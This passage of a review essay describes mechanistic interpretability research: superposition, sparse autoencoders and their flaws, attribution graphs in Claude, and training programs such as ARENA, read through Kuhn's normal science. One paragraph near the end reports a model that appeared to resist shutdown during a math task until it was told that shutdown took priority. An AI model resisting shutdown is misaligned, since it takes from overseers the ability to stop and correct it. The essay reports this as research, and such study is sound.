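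Another explanation for polysemanticity is that some words have several meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about both money and rivers looks polysemantic, but it may simply detect the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neuron activity for pairs of sentences in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. Activity was more similar when the sentences used the same word with different meanings than when they used different words for the same meaning. Among inputs that contained such ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a neuron labeled polysemantic had the word in common. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores in GPT-2 for this, only about 10% of the neurons labeled polysemantic lost the label, which they call a conservative estimate. Most polysemantic neurons must still be explained by superposition or something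 else.

A better argument for superposition starts from the number of features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that a model must use superposition if it represents more concepts linearly than it has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that researchers have already observed this, because sparse autoencoders extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions. But researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary before training, so a dictionary with millions of entries shows that the model has millions of features only if the entries correspond to features.

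Chris Olah made a related argument in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A dictionary of 13 million features included some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there, so Olah guessed that the true number of features was at least a hundred times larger. Models do contain information about more things than they have dimensions, but each thing doesn't necessarily have its own direction. A network can represent all sixteen combinations of four colors and four shapes with eight features, one for each color and shape, and it might similarly represent a coffee shop as a combination of more general features.

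There is less evidence about whether networks can *compute* with features in superposition, not just store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. As the features became sparser, more of its neurons became polysemantic, and it handled more features than it had neurons. A later toy model also seemed to do this, computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the model's advantage came from unintended mixing of the inputs and vanished without it. Researchers had misread a model small enough to analyze completely, which is a reason for caution when interpreting large ones.

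In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and by then some researchers thought it was the wrong explanation.

### Features that are not single directions

The toy model gives every feature a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found exceptions by grouping similar entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lie in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction captures the day.

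To find out whether models use these circles, the team gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49. The team then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 problems, so having the circle doesn't by itself show that a model can calculate with it.

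Engels and colleagues proposed a revised superposition hypothesis in which each feature can occupy a few dimensions and different features remain nearly perpendicular. Olah accepted the point and wrote that the 2022 definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Circular features contradict only the first claim. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to that, but that if features were not linear, basic questions such as how to interpret weights would be open again.

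He also suggested that a feature is more naturally multidimensional if it is continuous, for example if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen hints of this in Mistral 7B. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested it further, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation partway toward the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In ordinary text, activations gathered in seven clusters with little between them. The days of the week therefore look more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. That makes them somewhat closer to the toy model's polygons, although the toy model doesn't explain why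 they are in calendar order.

Some representations are not linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, that represents positions in a sequence as concentric layers. Such cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are linear directions. The weak version, that *some* are, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the linear features.

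Test results also depend on how researchers define the feature. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. This was a real discovery about the model, but it also shows that researchers can respond to a failed test by redefining the feature instead of doubting the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and to say whether the model uses the information or merely contains it.

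Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Among those they classified, nearly twice as many relied on the hypothesis to justify a method as tested it. Kuhn expected scientists to treat a paradigm's theory this way. But a method that can only return directions will return them whether or not the model's features are directions, so researchers cannot use its results to test the hypothesis unless they also try nonlinear alternatives.

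## Sparse autoencoders and the puzzles they set

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team first tried to train models without superposition. They ruled it out by training networks in which very few neurons, in some cases only one, could be active at once. To their surprise, many neurons still responded to unrelated things, so they gave up the approach.

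They illustrate the cause with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for both, which is another way polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

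The remaining option was to search for the features' directions after training. Powerful dictionary-learning algorithms already existed, but Bricken and colleagues chose a weaker one, the sparse autoencoder, because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the model itself could not read. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's MLP layers, so it should be about as good as the model at telling features apart.

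### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector from one place in a language model. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild it:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one *latent*. Each column of W_dec is that latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The rebuilt vector x̂ is a fixed starting point, b_dec, plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains on its activations to minimize

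‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers want to limit the *number* of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for training. They instead penalize the sum of the activations, which is called the L1 penalty. The directions must also have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

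The pentagon from the toy model shows why training with a sparsity penalty might find the right directions. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could reconstruct all five of its directions perfectly, but most directions would need two latents, and the activations would add up to 1.26 on average. A dictionary of the five true directions also reconstructs them perfectly, but it needs only one latent at a time, with an activation of 1, so it incurs a smaller penalty. This argument applies to a real model only if the model's activations are sums of a few directions.

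Researchers usually report three scores:

- *L0* is the average number of active latents per token.
- *Reconstruction error* is the average squared distance between x and x̂, often given as the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary explains.
- *Loss recovered* measures how well the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. A score of 100% means it does as well as before, and 0% means it does as badly as when zeros replace x. For example, if the model's normal loss is 3, its loss with zeros is 8 and its loss with the reconstruction is 3.5, the dictionary has recovered 90%.

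None of these scores depends on what the latents mean. To label a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or they change its activation and watch how the model's output changes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes the same two approaches. With thousands of latents, another language model has to do the labeling. In the version used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 read five of the text fragments that activated a latent most strongly and proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on ten other fragments, half of them chosen at random. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

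### The first dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small research models. They compared 150 latents with the same number of directions from other sources, namely the model's own coordinates, random selection, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The last two are standard statistical methods for finding structure in data. The latents had clearly higher interpretability scores in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer their advantage was minimal. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the one labeled "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

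In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues returned to the indirect-object task. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence with one name, then patched in latent activations from a sentence with another. Changing the model's answer took fewer patches with latents than with principal components. This was a sensible test because it checked a new tool on a solved problem. But the dictionaries left a lot out. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

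*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared a month later and studied a much simpler network, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, in far more detail. The team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and concentrated on one with 4,096.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded similarly. Forcing the latent to its maximum value made the model write Arabic script. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

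To find out whether typical latents were this clear, one team member scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. To check that the dictionary reflected the network and not just patterns in the text, the team also trained one on a copy of the network with its weights shuffled. Many of that dictionary's latents fired on single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. The dictionary trained on the original network recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest such dictionary recovered 94.5%.

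*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. The training loss fell predictably with more computing power, so the team could use smaller runs to plan the largest one.

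The latents were more abstract than earlier ones. One in the smallest dictionary fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team forced it to a high value, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the team set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

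Steering of this kind is good evidence that a direction affects the model as its label suggests, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction that way, since ten times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure whether a latent fires every time its concept appears, and wrote that they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

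OpenAI followed within weeks. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which uses a residual stream replaced with zeros as the baseline. Zeroing the stream does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well. Gao and colleagues proposed instead estimating the compute needed to train a language model that performs as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. This came to about 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, a better guide than the 98.2% to how much of the model the dictionary missed.

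### Shrinkage and dead latents

The first dictionaries had obvious faults, and many researchers worked on repairing them in 2024. This work looks a lot like Kuhn's puzzle-solving, because the problems were well defined, everyone measured success the same way, and people assumed a solution existed.

*Shrinkage* is the clearest case, because it follows from the loss function. Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and suppose that the true activation lies along that direction with size a. The autoencoder chooses f to minimize

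(a − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so f = a − λ/2. If a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best value is f = 0.9. The loss is then 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, whereas the correct answer, f = 1, has a loss of 0.2, so minimizing the loss favors an underestimate. The shortfall is the same 0.1 for weaker activations, so an activation of 0.3 shrinks by a third and one below 0.1 becomes zero. A larger λ gives a sparser dictionary but increases the shortfall.

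Wright and Sharkey (2024) proposed a correction that scales the activations back up after training. But the penalty can also distort the directions, which rescaling doesn't repair. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to using the encoder both to determine which latents are active, where a penalty is useful, and to estimate how active they are, where a penalty only does harm. Their *gated* autoencoder separates these tasks and applies the penalty only to the first. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents to reach the same accuracy.

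*TopK* autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, do not use the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. To test for shrinkage, the team kept the chosen latents and their directions fixed and searched for activations that would reconstruct x more accurately. The improved values were larger on average in the older autoencoders, as the derivation predicts, but not in TopK autoencoders. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

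A third repair, the *JumpReLU* autoencoder, removes that restriction. Suppose a latent's input is 1 when its feature is present but 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. An ordinary ReLU outputs the false 0.3, and lowering the bias by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the true reading to 0.7. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 gives readings of 0 and 1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on the number of active latents. This training loss provides no usable gradient for the thresholds, so the team estimated one from the activations close to each threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed the model's activations more accurately than the gated version at the same sparsity, and at least as accurately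 as TopK.

The other fault was *dead latents*, which stop firing during training and never recover. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset theirs to match activations that the dictionary rebuilt badly. The problem returned in larger dictionaries. Of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had about 2% dead latents and the largest had 65%, which left some 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to help, and Gao and colleagues soon found two that did. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder as in the decoder, and added a second training goal in which dead latents are trained to rebuild what the live ones miss. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without such measures. With them, only 7% died in the 16-million-latent dictionary.

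In both cases researchers blamed the training recipe rather than the theory, as Kuhn expected scientists to do in normal science. The paper on gated autoencoders even noted that the method might be useful if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) was still proposing changes to the recipe two years later.

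One result from this period was harder to reconcile with the theory. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew, but their formula fitted much better if it included some error that would remain at any size. They had not been sure whether to expect such error, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. At the time, nobody treated this as a reason to doubt the method.

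### From activations to computations

A dictionary for one layer lists what is represented there, but it doesn't explain how the model got from one layer to the next. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the method's main limitations, because it describes the activations that a network's mechanisms work on, not the mechanisms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues had begun to address this by deleting latents one at a time and checking which latents in later layers changed, which let them trace a latent that predicts closing parentheses back to latents in earlier layers. The procedure is slow, and it treats everything between two layers as a black box.

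Two relatives of the sparse autoencoder address this. A *transcoder* has the same two-part design, but instead of rebuilding its input, it predicts the next step's activations, typically an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents can therefore stand in for the layer, which was attractive because earlier circuit studies had left MLP layers largely unexplained. A *crosscoder* can read from and rebuild several layers at once. This helps if a model spreads one feature across layers, because separate dictionaries would list that feature many times.

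In March 2025 Anthropic combined these ideas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replaced the model's MLP layers with these latents. They kept the attention patterns fixed at their original values and added correction terms for whatever the latents missed, so the output stayed the same. With attention fixed, the effect of one latent on another is a simple multiplication. An *attribution graph* shows the active latents as points and these effects as arrows, with the least important arrows removed.

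One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph has two main branches.

1. Latents for "Dallas" activate latents for Texas.
2. Latents for "capital" and "state" activate latents that push the model toward naming a capital city.
3. Both groups activate latents that promote the word "Austin".

There is also a weaker direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the account, the team suppressed the Texas latents and inserted the California ones from a similar prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento". So the model seems to get its answer at least partly by working out the state first. No earlier circuit study had found intermediate steps like these in a commercial model without first choosing which concepts to look for.

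The method gave the team a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they wrote, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot explain why a head attends where it does, which was the central question in the work on induction heads. The correction terms have no interpretation, and important information can pass through them. Each graph covers only one prompt, and the substitute latents may compute the right output in a different way from the original layers. Interventions like the one with California are evidence against this for particular steps, but they don't rule it out.

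Labels turned out to be a weak point too. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers described two latents from a cross-layer transcoder that both fired on "green" and promoted words related to green. When a prompt asked for the color of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second was connected to later latents for color codes in web pages. When a prompt asked for green's code, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

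The team collected ten groups of such lookalikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which latent in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual labeling information and 0.355 when it was also given the later latents that each one affects. The result means that a plausible label in an attribution graph needs an intervention to back it up. It doesn't show that most labels are useless, because the team picked these groups for having latents that looked alike.

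Other researchers kept adapting the basic autoencoder. An autoencoder normally describes one token at a time, so an ordinary conversation yields thousands of active latents, many of them about grammar or particular words. In June 2026 Anthropic published work by Der, Kamath and Thompson, who averaged the activations over each whole turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. They tried it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one exchange, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest latents in an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the one trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

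Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of dictionary. Given only the list of active latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary dictionary and 74% of the time with the averaged one. But 77% of the time, it preferred the averaged latents as a complete description of a turn. The better dictionary depends on whether the reader wants to know which words were used or what happened in the turn.

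Sparse autoencoders have also been used outside interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work that uses their dictionaries to filter training data, build search systems and strengthen a model's refusals.

### Whether better scores meant progress

Dictionaries improved quickly between 2023 and 2024 by the field's own measures. They became more accurate at a given sparsity, grew from thousands of latents to millions, and left fewer of them unused. Kuhn thought normal science was good at producing this kind of progress, because a community that agrees on its standards can tell when it has met them. But he also expected scientists to show from theory that their instruments measure what they are meant to. Nobody had shown that a dictionary with lower error and fewer active latents contains more of a model's real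 features.

Researchers can't tell from reconstruction and sparsity scores alone when to stop. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible activation. It would have ideal scores and explain nothing, though no real dictionary comes close to this extreme. Bricken and colleagues had raised the same problem at the start. They looked for a single measure to guide their work, found none satisfactory, and relied partly on reading the latents themselves.

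The repairs of 2024 made sparse autoencoders more accurate without clearly making their latents easier to interpret. Gated autoencoders were much more accurate than the originals, but in a small blinded study people found their latents only about as interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that randomly chosen JumpReLU, TopK and gated latents were similarly interpretable, despite the differences in accuracy. The extra accuracy can still count as an advance, because if two dictionaries are equally easy to read, the one that rebuilds more of the model explains more. Cunningham and colleagues made this argument for larger dictionaries. But the argument holds only if the extra accuracy comes from latents that people can read, and Gao and colleagues reported that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, still did not have one clear meaning.

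They also tried to measure quality more directly, with three tests. They checked whether any single latent tracked each of 61 known concepts, such as the sentiment of a text; whether simple word patterns could predict when a latent fires; and whether deleting a latent affected only a few of the model's possible next words. Dictionaries with more latents generally did better on all three. But allowing more latents to be *active* at once improved results on the first and third tests, up to a point, and worsened them on the second. So even with these more direct measures, the best level of sparsity depended on the test.

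Varying the original penalty did not settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues changed its weight and found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and error, with no point at which the dictionary suddenly fitted. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up a model's activations, although they thought it would take many more experiments to be sure. A natural stopping point would have given some reassurance that a model has one definite set of features, as the toy model does.

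Gao and colleagues wrote that the real aim was to find features useful for applications, and they listed steering, detecting anomalies and identifying circuits as uses that still needed study. Someone working on one of these tasks has little reason to care about L0, and would compare a dictionary with any other method that could do the task, including a linear probe that takes minutes to train.

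## Shared tools, problem lists and training programs

In Kuhn's account, students of a mature science learn it from textbooks and their end-of-chapter problems, and read few original papers until they begin their own research. Authors write these textbooks to fit the current paradigm and have to rewrite them after a revolution. What newcomers to interpretability learn, and how often it changes, is therefore evidence about whether the field has a paradigm.

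Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the series of web articles that presented early interpretability work on transformers, also included exercises for newcomers, informal video talks and descriptions of the team's software. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, offers a far larger set of exercises, free online. Callum McDougall founded it as a course in London, which lasts four to five weeks. One week covers transformers and interpretability, and others cover reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. Other courses also use the exercises. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes one that taught them on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, which 19 of 21 participants finished.

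### The ARENA exercises

ARENA participants first build a transformer from scratch. They then look for induction heads, analyze their QK and OV circuits, and move on to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. McDougall explained in *How ARENA course material gets made* that he replicates a paper before turning it into exercises. He chose the indirect-object paper to show what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like and to introduce the main ideas of circuit research. For the final week, ARENA suggests applying the same method to a different circuit or improving path patching. Physics students work on inclined-plane problems in much the same way, first repeating a known solution and then extending it.

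The exercises on sparse autoencoders follow a similar plan. In the October 2024 version, which McDougall described in *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, students did the following:

1. They trained the five-feature toy model of superposition and could then train an autoencoder on its activations. With a procedure for resetting dead latents, the autoencoder eventually recovered all five features in every run.
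2. They loaded existing dictionaries for real language models, rebuilt the displays that researchers use to label latents, and looked for latents involved in the indirect-object task.
3. They traced how latents in one layer affect latents in another, and used transcoders to do this for MLP layers.
4. They learned to train dictionaries of their own, with case studies that included Google's Gemma-2B and a model that plays Othello.

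Whoever builds the toy data in the first exercise chooses its features, so students can check whether the autoencoder found them. They can't do this for Gemma-2B, because nobody has a list of its true features. The exercise is evidence that an autoencoder can find a language model's features only if language models resemble the toy, but a student who watches it find all five directions will naturally expect it to work on a language model too. Kuhn thought exemplars shape scientists' expectations in this way, mostly to their benefit.

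Some exercises are literal puzzles. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, inspired by McDougall's monthly challenges, provide a small network trained on a simple task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. The solver has to work out the network's algorithm. A network that does the task must compute the answer somehow, but its method may be hard for a person to describe.

Interest in ARENA has grown. About 350 people applied for the September 2024 course, which had 33 participants. About 280 applied a year later, and 571 applied for the course that began in May 2026, which 26 people finished. These figures don't measure demand for interpretability alone, but 15 of 29 participants in ARENA's January 2026 course named interpretability as their favorite part of the curriculum, as did 9 of 26 in the next course.

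Four members of the 2024 group had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the course, and 24 more were applying or planned to. Six members of the later group had such jobs, but all six had received their offers before the course began. In ARENA's survey, participants in the later group rated their confidence at identifying circuits as 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.9 afterward. These ratings are only self-assessments, but the question's inclusion shows that the organizers think a week of interpretability should teach participants to find circuits.

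### How the syllabus changed

The published topic lists for the interpretability week show what the organizers kept and what they changed.

| Topic | September 2024 and January 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Indirect object identification | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Linear probes | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Steering | Listed | Listed | Listed |
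| Superposition | Listed | Listed | Optional exercises |
| Sparse autoencoders | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Attribution graphs | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Activation oracles | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The lists for September 2024 and January 2026 are identical, although sparse autoencoders lost much of their standing between those dates. Soon after the January list, McDougall announced new exercises in *New ARENA material* on linear probes, attribution graphs and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also split the long set on sparse autoencoders into one part on individual dictionaries and another on circuits made of latents. The second part now includes building an attribution graph from scratch, so the material on dictionary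 methods grew in early 2026.

In 2024, superposition and sparse autoencoders came directly after the introduction to interpretability, but they were later moved down the order. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists the chapter's twelve sets as they stood in August. Linear probes came directly after the introduction, followed by steering and then sparse autoencoders, and the set on the theory of superposition was last. Students who follow this order learn the simple methods first and can compare sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, with them.

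The October 2026 list is probably a selection of ARENA's material, so the absence of sparse autoencoders doesn't show that the course dropped them altogether. The list also omits activation oracles and attribution graphs, which the course had added only that year, and the announcement said that the structure would stay broadly the same.

The two circuit exemplars stayed in ARENA's syllabus throughout, and not simply because they are classics. McDougall's policy is that an interpretability topic should be an active area of research, and he left out causal tracing, an influential early method for locating facts in a model, partly because few people were still working on it. Physics courses have no such rule, and students still roll balls down inclined planes, an experiment physicists no longer research. ARENA's policy therefore causes some turnover in the syllabus that would happen even in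 a field with a secure paradigm.

The syllabus also depends heavily on a few people. McDougall co-wrote the 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. All three guest speakers for the interpretability week in January 2026 belonged to that team, and "pragmatic interpretability" is the team's own name for its new approach. The changes to the syllabus may therefore reflect the opinion of one influential group more than a consensus. In June 2026, one participant also asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability now that industry's priorities had shifted.

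McDougall also changed his advice on how to study. In earlier versions of the course, he told people to write the code without an AI assistant because they needed to understand details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention. In 2026 he suggested that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only selected exercises themselves. He still wanted them to learn skepticism, and in one exercise they have to explain mechanistically why a steering experiment failed. If Kuhn was right about how much scientists learn from standard problems, people who skip most of the exercises will have less in common than one would expect from their shared syllabus.

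### Guides and apprenticeships

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now runs DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote several of the field's introductory guides. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, he gathered terms scattered across many papers and tried to provide a canonical source for them. Authors in the immature fields Kuhn described had no such common ground to rely on.

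Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* describes what a newcomer should know before starting research, including the key concepts, how the parts of a transformer fit together, and how to use the standard tools. He saw no sharp boundary between reading and research, because experiments on small models are quick, and he advised readers to engage with a paper by loading the model and testing the basic claims. Around the start of 2023 he also published a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty so that beginners could find one they could manage. Most were concrete extensions of existing work, the kind of problem Kuhn expected a good exemplar to provide.

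Nanda's advice about methods later changed. In his introductory talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said that his team was focusing on sparse autoencoders and that he was particularly excited about them. By July 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he was advising researchers to start with the simplest technique available and try something more elaborate only if that fails.

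Nanda's example was a model that appeared to resist being shut down while it worked through a set of math problems. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and hypothesized that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The team then told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, and the resistance disappeared. They ended the project there, without looking at any activations. Kuhn's normal scientists try the methods of their paradigm first, so this is unusual advice from someone who trains interpretability researchers. Nanda also thought the field had probably become too popular compared with other work on AI safety.

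MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, is closer to an apprenticeship, with fellows working under mentors from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the autumn program ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from September 28 to December 4. More than 80% of fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months. Some fellows come from ARENA. McDougall released his autoencoder exercises separately from the ARENA course partly because people in the interpretability groups at MATS wanted them.

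MATS divided the autumn program into seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, and policy and governance. Interpretability did not have its own track and presumably fits under empirical research. This suggests that MATS treats interpretability as one kind of empirical safety research rather than a separate discipline, though the way it groups mentors doesn't show how many of them work on interpretability.

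### Software and ready-made dictionaries

ARENA's exercises rely on three tools that many researchers also use. *TransformerLens*, which Nanda created, is a software library that gives the parts of different language models common names and lets users save or change their activations. *SAELens* is a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. *Neuronpedia* is a website where people can look up individual latents and the texts that activate them most strongly. To find out what a model represents when it reads about France, for instance, a researcher could use them together:

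1. Run the prompt in TransformerLens and save the activation vector from one layer.
2. Load a dictionary for that layer in SAELens and calculate which latents are active.
3. Look up the strongest latents on Neuronpedia.
4. Change one latent's activation, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

Tools like these let a beginner repeat in an afternoon work that once required a team's private code. They also make results easier to compare, because two groups can test the same latent in the same dictionary. But a fault in a popular dictionary, or a misleading label, can affect many papers at once. ARENA guards against this to some extent by having students write their own code for attribution graphs before they use *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds the graphs for them.

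Large dictionaries are expensive to train, so most academic groups depend on published ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models. In December 2025, it released *Gemma Scope 2* for the Gemma 3 models, months after its interpretability team had made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks they do better by building a dataset for it. The team judged the method useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. A public collection fits this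 judgment, since one team pays for the training and others can explore the results. It also means that researchers can use, and even supply, a shared tool without hoping that it will reveal a model's true features.

### A common list of open problems

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, about thirty researchers in all, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda's earlier list had mostly given newcomers projects to do, while this paper set an agenda for the whole field, including its foundations. It identified unsolved problems at every step of reverse engineering, from choosing parts to testing explanations.

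Several of their complaints about sparse dictionary learning are puzzles in Kuhn's sense. Dictionaries reconstruct activations too inaccurately, take a lot of compute to train for large models, and need adapting to networks other than standard transformers. Researchers can work on any of these problems without questioning the method, and a better training recipe or a more efficient algorithm would count as a solution.

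Others question the method itself:

- It assumes that features are linear directions, though networks contain many nonlinear operations.
- It rewards sparsity, but a description with few active latents isn't necessarily one that people can understand or one that matches the model's own concepts.
- It does not explain how features are arranged. A dictionary could contain a latent for each day of the week without explaining why the days lie in order around a circle.
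- It breaks up activations and leaves open how the network's weights produce them.

No improvement in reconstruction accuracy would answer these objections, because a dictionary could be perfectly accurate and still have all four faults.

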